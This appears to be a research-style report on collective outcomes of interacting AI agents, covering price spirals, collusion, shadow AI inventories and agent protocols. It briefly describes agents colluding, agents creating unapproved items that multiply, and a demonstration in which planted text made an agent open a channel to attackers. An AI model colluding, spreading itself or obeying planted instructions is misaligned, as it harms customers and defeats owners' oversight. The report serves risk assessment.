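# Collective Outcomes That No Party Controls in Systems of Interacting AI Agents

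## What it means that no party controls an outcome

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. Organisations and individuals now run such agents, and agents acting for different owners can meet in shared documents, in marketplaces and on the open web. Their combined actions can produce a result that none of the owners chose, and sometimes one that nobody could foresee or stop in time. Much simpler programs produced such results well before language models did, and one case from 2011 is simple enough to check by hand.

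In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his laboratory went to buy a copy and found the cheaper of the two priced at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen checked the page repeatedly and soon worked out how each price was set. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen posted the story on 22 April, according to Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*.

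Since 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, one full round raised both prices by about 27%. The multipliers match the prices Eisen recorded. Starting from bordeebook's price of $3,536,675.57, which he recorded early on, eight rounds at this rate give a figure within $50 of the peak. A price that starts at $100 is 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds. It passes $23 million at n = 52, less than two months at one round a day.

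Each rule makes sense by itself. A seller that wants to offer the cheapest copy slightly undercuts its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. Either program would settle after one step against a human seller with a fixed price, but together they raise their prices without limit because the product of their multipliers is greater than 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have caused this. Someone inspecting only one of the programs would not have found the runaway increase, and at most would have noticed that the program had no upper limit on its price.

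We can classify this event by asking whether anyone intended the outcome, could foresee it, or could stop it in time. Neither seller intended it, since both listed the book to sell it. Whether anyone could foresee it is less clear. Neither seller could derive the spiral from its own multiplier alone, but anyone who knew both multipliers could, and Eisen was predicting the next prices from outside. Either seller could have stopped the spiral on any day by changing one number, and one of them eventually did, apparently before anybody had paid.

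An *uncontrolled outcome* is a result of interaction that no party intended and that no party could foresee or stop in time. The price of the fly book does not qualify, because the sellers had time to stop it, although nobody intended it or was watching it. If the price began near $100, it had been climbing for about 40 days when Eisen's laboratory came across it. If the same two rules had run once a second, the price would have passed $23 million in under a minute, before either seller had opened the page, and the outcome would have qualified. Whether a party "could" foresee or stop an outcome therefore depends on the information and access it really had and the speed at which the system really ran.

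### Agents, principals and emergent outcomes

The booksellers' programs were fixed formulas, and whether they count as agents depends on the definition. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion, uses the classical definition, under which an agent is any autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts to achieve goals. A repricing program fits that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, covers only agents built on language models. It requires an agent to plan, act and observe in a loop, which excludes a model that answers one prompt and stops. From here on, "AI agent" has this narrower sense. Fixed formulas are easier to predict than these agents. Eisen worked out both sellers' rules to several decimal places by watching a web page for a few days. Nobody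 can do that with a language model, whose behaviour can shift with small changes in the wording of its instructions.

A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel that has this effect as a link, whether it is a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. No one has to design the link. The booksellers, for example, exchanged no messages but were linked through public prices. Several running copies of one agent also form a multi-agent system, since each copy has its own context and acts separately.

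The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term the same way. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The two can differ. If an employer deploys an assistant to keep one employee's calendar, the employer is the deployer and the employee is the principal. The principal, the deployer and whoever runs the marketplace or network where the agents met all count as parties when the question is whether any party could have stopped something.

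An *emergent outcome* results from interaction between agents and does not show when each agent is examined alone. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* states that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that evaluations of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. The boundary between individual and emergent failures is not always sharp. Reid and colleagues concede that many multi-agent failures carry forward or enlarge a mistake that one agent would have made anyway. If an agent invents a figure and nine others build on it, the invention is an ordinary fault of one agent and only its spread is emergent. Emergent outcomes can also be good, and people connect agents because they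 hope for results that no single agent would reach.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Most later work cites this taxonomy or uses a similar one.

*Miscoordination* is failure between agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although each was following its own rules correctly. Because the researchers built in the conflict, the experiment measures how often the models fail when their rules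 conflict, but not how often such conflicts would arise on real roads.

*Conflict* is failure between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for any other. Their example from language models is GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents draw on a shared fishery, pasture or similar resource. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

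*Collusion* is cooperation where the rest of us want competition. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust prices to market data. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted towards collusion. These were pricing algorithms, not language models, and the case for collusion rests on the margins, since nobody found an agreement between the stations.

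By their own definitions, the fly book looks more like conflict than collusion, though it appears in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets. Each seller ended with a price at which it could sell nothing, and either could have done better without making the other worse off.

Any of these failures can come about in several ways, and Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors, which they call neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive:

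- *Information asymmetries*: one agent knows something that another does not, and may gain by hiding it.
- *Network effects*: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- *Selection pressures*: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with unwanted habits.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another set up feedback loops, as the two repricing programs did.
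- *Commitment and trust*: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help both sides, while firm commitments can also serve as threats.
- *Emergent agency*: a combination of harmless agents has goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
- *Multi-agent security*: connections between agents open ways of attack that an isolated agent would not offer.

This taxonomy serves a different purpose from the three questions. If two firms are pleased that their pricing agents collude, customers suffer, but the firms intended the outcome or at least welcomed it and let it continue. An assessor often cannot see what another organisation's agent is trying to achieve, which makes it hard to tell conflict from miscoordination while events are under way. It is easier to establish who knew what and who had access to an off switch.

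*Collaborative risk* is risk that comes from agents working together and not from a fault in any one of them, but its usage is unsettled, and work on the dangers of collaboration differs in who is collaborating with whom. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers agents that collude, dividing up roles and sharing information to carry out operations that would be hard or impossible for one agent. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers people who work with AI, where overloaded reviewers start to trust too readily and long reliance erodes their skill. Adding more agents makes these problems worse. The term fits the booksellers poorly because they did not collaborate.

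"Multi-agent risk" is the safer term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes such risks to both the agents' incentives and the structure of the system. One anonymous respondent expected people to lose track of millions of agents whose joint behaviour "we never foresaw or intended". Another comment describes multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk of their own. That seems right for much of the list above, but not for a price spiral that can't occur without two sellers.

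### Who is in a position to stop it

Whether anyone can stop an outcome depends largely on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three governance tiers by the least common authority that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer that runs its own pipeline of agents for processing claims can inspect, change or switch off all of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. Each can switch off only its own agents, and any further control depends on the rules and whoever administers them. *Open environments* have no central authority. A company whose agent deals with unknown agents on the public internet can verify what it is told and limit what its own agent may do, but otherwise relies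 on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

The booksellers were in the federated tier. Both sold on Amazon's marketplace, and a marketplace can in principle refuse a price of $23 million for a textbook that used to sell for $100, even if neither seller has noticed it. The open web has no third party that can do this. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, however sophisticated they are. For example, a company that governs forty agents leaves the singular tier as soon as one of them starts dealing with outside parties.

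Having a single owner does not guarantee control, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene, and that many copies of one agent repeat the same flaw. The owner then has the authority to stop the outcome but not the time. When a system spans several organisations, no single one has that authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that compounding failures call for measures "that no single party can implement alone".

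*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses interacting agents under the heading of reliability. According to the report, when a lead agent splits a task among subagents, an error in one part can spread to the others and grow. Agents built on the same underlying model, or using the same tools, may fail together. People have fewer chances to intervene than with a system that only produces text for them to read. After a failure, it may be hard to identify when and how it occurred, and therefore to decide who is liable. Bengio and colleagues add that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems is limited, and they question how far research on older kinds of software agents applies.

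They reserve "loss of control" for a much graver situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An outcome that no party controls can be far less serious. For example, a market can swing sharply, cause damage within ten minutes and be back under control within hours.

### Agents in use in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Firms had many agents but were not connecting them across business functions. Most agents worked inside the firm on tasks whose results a person or a program could check. Customer-facing agents had narrow duties, and where several took part, they usually worked in turn, each handing the whole case to the next. The main exceptions were coding tools that start helper agents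 to work in parallel, and different employees' assistants that encounter each other in shared documents, calendars or code.

These are impressions from a modest number of conversations (the acknowledgements thank ten people for them), and firms cannot describe agents they do not know they have. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reviews work that describes unapproved AI tools as a governance blind spot. A vendor's figure also seems to conflict with these impressions. Trent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration*, cites data from the software company Databricks that multi-agent workflows among its more than 20,000 customers grew by 327% in four months. The two could both be true, because growth of 327% from almost nothing would still leave few workflows, and "workflow" may well include the simple hand-offs that Reid and colleagues saw.

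A run that OpenAI carried out in September 2026 is at the other extreme. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company set separate groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem and let agents communicate within their group. From time to time, it passed the best ideas from each group to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, a number Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports. The agents reached the answer after about 88 hours, and the work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents.

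That is more than eight messages a second, day and night. No group of people can read that fast, so supervision has to rely on automatic monitoring and isolation from the outside world, and OpenAI reports that it used both. OpenAI also got exactly the outcome it wanted, and every agent was its own. The run therefore shows that very large populations of agents are practical, but it is not evidence of how such a population would behave with 10,000 different principals.

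Some companies cannot reliably stop even their own agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat research finding that 21% of enterprises cannot halt an agent's runaway spending in real time, and that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once. Spending should be easy to control, since the firm owns both the agent and the money. Companies do seem to be growing more careful. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let automated checks alone approve certain changes to live systems or were preparing to do so within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the August figure at 56%. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who responded, and more than half of these organisations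 were still removing, or planning to remove, human reviewers who might have noticed a problem with those changes.

### The order of the checks

To answer the three questions about a particular system, an assessor first needs to list its agents, including those nobody approved, because later checks will miss any agent left off the list. The assessor then identifies the connections between the agents, the places where technical standards differ, and the people who can see, authorise and answer for what the agents do. The next step is to examine the mechanisms one at a time: price coordination, depleted resources and market feedback; shared conventions and shared errors; and the spread of a mistake or a planted instruction. Because mechanisms can also combine, the assessor then tests the whole population. An incident with OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides a real case on which to try this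 sequence. It makes sense to set limits and choose who enforces them only after this work.

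## Find the agents that are running, including unapproved ones

Employees have long used software that their IT department never approved, which researchers call *shadow IT*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) traces the research on it up to today's agents, and two of the older findings still apply. A review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. A study of 27 shadow systems followed them after discovery. Only then could the organisation phase a system out, replace it or take over its management.

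In a 2025 article, which Canale and Soulis quote, Silic and colleagues applied the idea to AI and defined *shadow AI* as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". This definition covers both an employee who pastes a paragraph into ChatGPT and an agent that holds the password to a company database. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) uses a narrower term for employees' use of personal AI accounts, which are outside the employer's login and monitoring systems.

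Most evidence on shadow AI concerns chatbots, so its use here is limited. A chatbot that answers one person affects other agents only through what that person does with the answer.

### What an unapproved agent can do that a chatbot cannot

An employee can leak confidential data through a chatbot, but the chatbot does nothing further until the employee types again. An agent keeps running commands and changing files on its own, with the rights of the person who started it. It often holds credentials, such as a key to a paid service or standing permission to read a mailbox, that work until they expire or someone revokes them. It can also encounter other agents in a shared document or code repository, where the other agents' owners may be unable to tell whose agent it is.

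Canale and Soulis point out that agents also leave behind scripts, scheduled tasks and connections to other services that nobody approved. Some of these items call a language model themselves and could create more. In Canale and Soulis's model, a share δ of the unapproved items disappears each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them. A share φ of the items are agentic, and each of those creates σ new items a month. If we ignore the items people build, their number is multiplied by 1 − δ + σφ each month, so it grows exponentially whenever σφ is greater than δ.

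In Canale and Soulis's illustration, σφ is 0.10. If 5% of the items disappear each month, the stock grows by 5% a month without any human help and doubles in about 14 months. If 15% disappear, it settles at 10 items per employee. They chose these numbers to show the two regimes, and they know of no measurement of σ. Counting abandonment as removal may also be too optimistic, because a forgotten agent on a schedule keeps running, unlike a forgotten spreadsheet.

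### How unapproved agents arrive

The simplest way for an unapproved agent to enter a company is for an employee to download a coding agent or write a short script that calls a model. Canale and Soulis cite a study by the security company Snyk of nearly 10,000 developer environments. It found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Companies may have approved many of these servers, but Snyk found some that were not in their central inventories.

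An employee can also give an outside tool access to a company account by clicking a button. Tilo (2026), in *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets*, reports a poll of 400 North American IT and security professionals by DNSFilter, a company that sells internet filtering. At 46.1% of firms, an employee had connected an unapproved AI tool to the firm's Google, Microsoft or single sign-on accounts. Among organisations whose staff use AI for work, 36.8% let employees approve such access themselves and notify IT afterwards, and another 6.5% let them approve it without notifying IT. An "AI tool" here can be a program that only reads data or an agent that can change it.

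Other agents come inside software that the organisation has already approved. Managers interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* complained that vendors switch on AI features without notice, or mention them only in the small print of an update. A list of approved products would not show these changes, because the product's name stays the same.

There is much less evidence on agents that keep running after their owner has left or lost interest. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis found two background services, belonging to Anthropic's Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application, that ran even when nobody was using the applications. Nobody had abandoned these services, but they show that a running process does not mean someone is using the application.

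Credentials give a more indirect clue. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 46% of organisations secure the machine identities (the accounts and keys that programs use) in their AI workflows. Of those, 55% manage the identities over their whole life cycle. So about a quarter of the organisations (0.46 × 0.55) have a process that should retire an agent's credentials when its owner leaves. All of them had suffered a data breach, so companies in general may do better.

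### Why employees do not wait for approval

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations that run critical infrastructure: 10 in water and sewerage, 10 in energy and 7 in communications. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026, and each lasted 45 to 60 minutes. More than half the interviewees were executives or senior managers. Three researchers coded six interviews together to develop a shared scheme, then coded the rest separately.

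Interviewees from all but one organisation described unapproved AI use as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people did it. They rarely suspected malice and gave mostly practical reasons. Staff wanted to draft and summarise faster, and they already had ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones. Some executives encouraged experiments before any rules existed. Old internal systems, including databases from the 1980s, made outside tools look better. Organisations that plan their budgets four or five years ahead were slow to buy an approved tool, and by the time some of them wrote a policy, staff were in the habit of using unapproved ones.

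None of the interviewees had seen an unapproved agent. However, some managers had learned of home-made systems for searching company documents only when the builders wanted to share them, and others described administrators who could install anything. It would be just as easy to keep a home-made agent secret. The interviews are decent evidence that unapproved agents were uncommon in these organisations in early 2026, but weak evidence that there were none.

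### What the surveys count

The most useful surveys measure quite different things. Canale and Soulis relay the results from Microsoft, Melbourne and Snyk.

| Survey | Sample | Run by | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work Trend Index, 2024 | 31,000 people | Microsoft and LinkedIn | 78% of people who use AI at work bring their own tools | Mostly chatbots |
| Global study of trust in AI, 2025 | 48,000 people | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 44% of employees have used AI against their employer's policies | AI tools of any kind |
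| Developer environments, 2026 | Nearly 10,000 environments | Snyk, a security vendor | 50.8% of developers have a tool server for agents | Agent equipment, approved or not |
| Shadow AI poll, 2026 | 400 IT and security professionals | DNSFilter, a filtering vendor | 46.1% of firms had an unapproved tool connected to company accounts | Tools with account access |
| Cost of a Data Breach, 2026 | 602 organisations with a breach | Ponemon Institute, for IBM | 43% for incidents involving shadow AI | Unapproved AI of any kind |

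The last figure, 43%, gets the most attention because it was 20% a year earlier. IBM (2026) does not give it in the study's press release, and other accounts leave it unclear what it is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive calls it a share of security incidents, but the earlier 20% was a share of the organisations surveyed, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. If the 43% is also a share of organisations, it represents about 259 of the 602 in the study. Either way, it does not measure how common such incidents are among companies in general, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach.

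Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* adds that the sample is not statistical, that each year's study draws different organisations, and that IBM sells the kind of products the findings support. The share of organisations that regularly audit for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%, so more searching probably does not explain the rise, though a different mix of organisations might.

DNSFilter's poll has a similar problem. The article's summary says one in five firms had a security incident from an unapproved connection, but the body of the article gives the figure as 20.1% "of these firms", which apparently means those where an employee had made such a connection. On that reading, only about 9% of all the firms polled had an incident (0.461 × 0.201).

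None of these surveys counts unapproved agents. Snyk comes closest to counting agents, and DNSFilter comes closest to counting unapproved access. An organisation that wants to know how many unapproved agents it has must look for them itself.

### Searching the machines

Canale and Soulis built an open-source program, Agent Detector, that searches Windows laptops. They sort what it might find into nine classes:

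- coding agents that run from the command line
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- agents and assistants added to other code editors
- programs that run models locally
- agentic browsers and browser extensions
- software frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as tool servers

Each class of agent leaves traces in some of six places: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and the history that Windows keeps. The commercial agent Claude Code left traces in all six. A home-made agent written as a short Python script left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell it was running.

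Ordinary programs can leave the same two traces. If the same script connects to a public index of software packages instead of a model, it behaves identically but is no longer an agent. Canale and Soulis call such a program a *behavioural twin*. A rule based only on the pattern of processes and connections must flag both programs or miss both. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service the program connects to, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It reports a probable agent when a program both reaches a model and runs a shell.

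The test of Agent Detector ran five times on one laptop, with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, 3 of which were behavioural twins of agents. Agent Detector found each of the 12 agents in a majority of runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. It missed two agents in two runs each, for 56 detections in 60 attempts. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour found 9 and 10 of the agents, and each wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless workloads, including all 3 twins. Because the test included only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's detection rate is wide, from 74% to 100%.

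Even that range is optimistic, because Canale and Soulis corrected the program after seeing its errors on some of these same cases, and because the test scanned within seconds of each agent's start. In normal use the program scans once an hour. When they scanned an intermittently connected agent at 40 random moments, they caught it 15 times. If such an agent worked through an eight-hour day, eight independent hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). But a script that runs for five seconds once a day, at a random time, would be running during an hourly scan on only about one day in 720.

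Many AI services also share network addresses with unrelated websites. The program can identify these services only while the laptop keeps a record of looking up their addresses, which was never longer than five minutes in the tests. The program missed one agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary and another that ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. It does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud or on personal devices. Nobody has yet tried it across a real company.

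### Estimating how many agents remain hidden

Two searches can give a rough idea of what both have missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 60 agents, another finds 50, and 30 agents appear on both lists. The second search found 30 of the 60 agents already known from the first, or half of them. If it also found half of all the agents, then its 50 finds imply a total of 100:

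60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents, so about 20 of the estimated 100 remain hidden. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, the same agents tend to be easy for everyone to find. Suppose a company has 50 commercial agents and 100 home-made scripts, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any given commercial agent but only a 10% chance of finding any given script. Each search will find about 55 agents (45 + 10), and about 41.5 will be on both lists (40.5 + 1). The estimate is then 55 × 55 / 41.5, or about 73, but the true number is 150. The large overlap makes the searches look thorough, though it consists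 almost entirely of commercial agents. Agents that neither search can detect, such as those in personal cloud accounts, do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

The two searches should therefore rely on different kinds of evidence. Combining network logs with Agent Detector works poorly because both depend largely on a list of known AI services, so both would miss the same unlisted intermediary. It is better to combine a scan of laptops with a review of which outside tools have access to company accounts. Emerging Europe also suggests checking expense claims for AI subscriptions, which could reveal an agent that never runs on a company laptop.

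The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers mainly laptops and the other mainly cloud accounts, few agents will appear in both, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching does the same. If the assessor fails to recognise 10 of the 30 shared agents, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. Both searches must therefore count the same thing over the same period. Agent Detector counts one finding per tool and user, so it would merge several copies of an agent that one person runs. Those copies need separate entries for later checks.

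Each inventory entry should record the agent's principal and deployer, the machine or account where it runs, its credentials, the shared files and other agents it can reach, and someone who can switch it off. It should also record which search found the agent, because the estimate depends on that. An agent with no known owner should still be included, with the owner marked as unknown.

### From hidden agents to outcomes that nobody controls

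Widespread unapproved use of AI (shadow AI) is well established, but the evidence gets weaker at each step from there to collective outcomes that no party controls. There is good evidence that many developers run agents, but much less on how many of those agents are unapproved or how many run outside software teams. According to Emerging Europe, 49% of the shadow AI incidents in IBM's study involved lost or compromised data, and 42% disrupted operations. Each of these harms fell on a single organisation, and an employee with a chatbot could have caused many of them.

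None of these studies documents an unapproved agent setting off a chain of events among other agents. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could multiply without human help, but nobody has measured how fast they do so. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* warns that failures at one infrastructure operator can spread to others, but its interviewees reported no major incidents and no unapproved agents.

Hidden agents make an outcome harder to stop. If one of two agents in a feedback loop is missing from the inventory, its organisation may see the effects without knowing which program to halt, and a failure it could have ended in minutes may last for days. But a feedback loop can form without a hidden agent. Both booksellers in the fly-book case presumably knew they were running a pricing program.

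### Bans and approved alternatives

Bello and Hastings conclude from a model that banning personal AI tools leaves an organisation with almost as much risk as doing nothing. Canale and Soulis cite this as evidence that prohibition alone does not work, but the result follows from how the model defines a ban. Part of the model is a formula for the gap between the rules an organisation has and those it can enforce:

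gap = baseline gap × (1 − 0.90 × share of technical controls in use)

Bello and Hastings' model includes seven types of control, such as blocking websites or inspecting outgoing data. They define a ban as a written policy with none of these controls, so the share of controls in place is zero and the gap stays at the baseline. If the organisation also blocks AI websites, it has one of the seven controls, and the formula gives a gap about 13% smaller. They describe the model as directional rather than empirical.

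The interviews provide some evidence for and against bans. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. This favours bans, but it is a single case, and the managers there might not know what employees do on their own phones. Managers elsewhere expected strict blocking to push people onto personal devices, where the organisation can't see what they use. Every organisation blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, on government advice.

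Many of the organisations instead offered an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Interviewees believed this reduced unapproved use, but people kept using unapproved tools as well, especially where they found the approved one less capable. Some organisations blocked public tools only once a replacement was ready, which seems sensible because it removes the main reason for getting around the block. A 2025 French survey, described in Isarta's *Shadow AI*, found that pioneering organisations had gone through several responses and stood out for how quickly they moved between them. Neither the survey nor the interviews compare similar organisations under different policies, so the case for approved alternatives rests mainly on managers' judgement.

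Nearly all of this concerns chatbots, and a ban on agents may well work differently. An employee whose firm blocks ChatGPT can type the same question into a phone. Most agents are useful at work only if they can reach the company's files and accounts, and the company controls that access. Requiring IT to approve each new connection could therefore stop many unapproved agents, even if chatbot bans stop few people. It would not stop a script that runs on an employee's work laptop with the access rights the employee already has. To stop such scripts, the company would also have to restrict which programs its laptops can run, and developers would probably object because running new programs is much of their job.

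## Map how the agents connect and where technical standards differ

To turn the inventory into a map, the assessor can list which agents can write to and which can read each shared resource, such as a mailbox, folder or payment account. Each agent that can write to a resource has a one-way link to every other agent that can read it. If twelve assistants can all read and edit one office calendar, that calendar alone creates 12 × 11 = 132 links.

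Such links are easy to miss. Suppose an assistant enters a tentative hold for a meeting. Another assistant treats the hold as firm and moves a client call, and a colleague's assistant then books a flight around the new time. The records show three programs using a calendar, and every entry looks normal. Reid and colleagues describe a slower version, in which an agent writes something false into a shared file and other agents build on it until they all treat it as fact. They suggest marking verified entries and telling agents to give them more weight.

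Connections can also change while the agents run. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues cite, the security firm Zenity Labs used planted text to make an agent open a new chat connection and receive messages through it from the attackers' Telegram bot. A customer-service chat meant for people also belongs on the map as a link to outside agents, because a customer may send an agent to use it.

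### The layers of an interaction

When one company's agent buys something from another's, it looks up its budget, finds a seller, checks who the seller is, agrees on terms and pays. Each step needs a *protocol*, an agreed format and procedure for exchanging messages. Different groups write the protocols for different steps, and much of this work happens at three organizations. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts open-source projects for agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes them for the web.

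| Layer | What it settles | Main protocols and proposals | Host or originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | How an agent reads data and operates software | Model Context Protocol (MCP); WebMCP | Agentic AI Foundation; W3C |
| Messages between agents | How agents delegate tasks and return results | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Discovery | How an agent finds another and learns how to reach it | A2A's agent cards; a planned IETF protocol | Agentic AI Foundation; IETF |
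| Identity and permission | Who an agent is and what it may do | Two proposals named AAuth; AIMS | OpenID Foundation; IETF |
| Payment | Who approved a payment and how the money moves | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2); Agentic Commerce Protocol; x402 | Google; OpenAI and Stripe; Coinbase |

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the version of 28 July 2026 drops the opening exchange that set up a session in earlier versions, and servers now handle each request independently. MCP is less suited to connecting agents to each other. MCP's *Agents Charter* acknowledges that developers typically present another agent as an ordinary tool, which leaves delegation and back-and-forth conversation to "ad hoc conventions".

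A2A is meant for that case. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). That version added signed cards. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do what the card lists or that both sides mean the same thing by "delivery".

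In October 2026, the IETF approved a working group on agent discovery called DAWN. It will specify how a program can look up, for example, all the agents in a shop or all those belonging to a particular company. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them.

Proposals overlap most on identity and permission. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three of them, two of which happen to share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application access to their account in another. Two suppliers could therefore both promise "AAuth support" but sell systems that can't work together. The third proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS),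 is under development at the IETF.

At the payment layer, Google Cloud and PayPal are combining A2A with AP2, which handles payment authorisation. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol covers checkout through an AI assistant, and Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for a web request directly. These protocols overlap only partly. Techvisory's *The TCP/IP Moment for AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's overview, lists another commerce protocol, UCP, beside AP2. "ACP" can mean either the Agentic Commerce Protocol or IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025.

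### Where standards work stands in December 2026

The Agentic AI Foundation took over A2A on 17 August 2026, so it now oversees the main protocols for both tools and messages. The foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

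The IETF is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it held a session to list the many efforts on communication between agents, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. In July it debated forming a working group, agentproto, on managing the shared context of a task as it passes between agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands of 154 to 51 for forming the group, but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the result. DAWN's October charter names agentproto as a group to coordinate with, so the IETF had either formed it by then or expected to. In November, IETF participants were still discussing whether to form a group on auditing.

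Most of W3C's work on agents takes place in community groups, which are easy to start and do not issue formal W3C standards. Two of them, on agents' memory and on declarations about agents, began on the same day (W3C, *public-new-work@w3.org from June 2026*, 2026). The W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group comes closest to addressing the problem of shared meaning. Its draft charter argues that existing approaches deal with transport or with particular models, and proposes common ways to express identity, delegation and intent. Microsoft and Google are also developing WebMCP at W3C to let agents use a web page's functions through the browser. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) corrects an earlier post that had described WebMCP as simply MCP in a browser.

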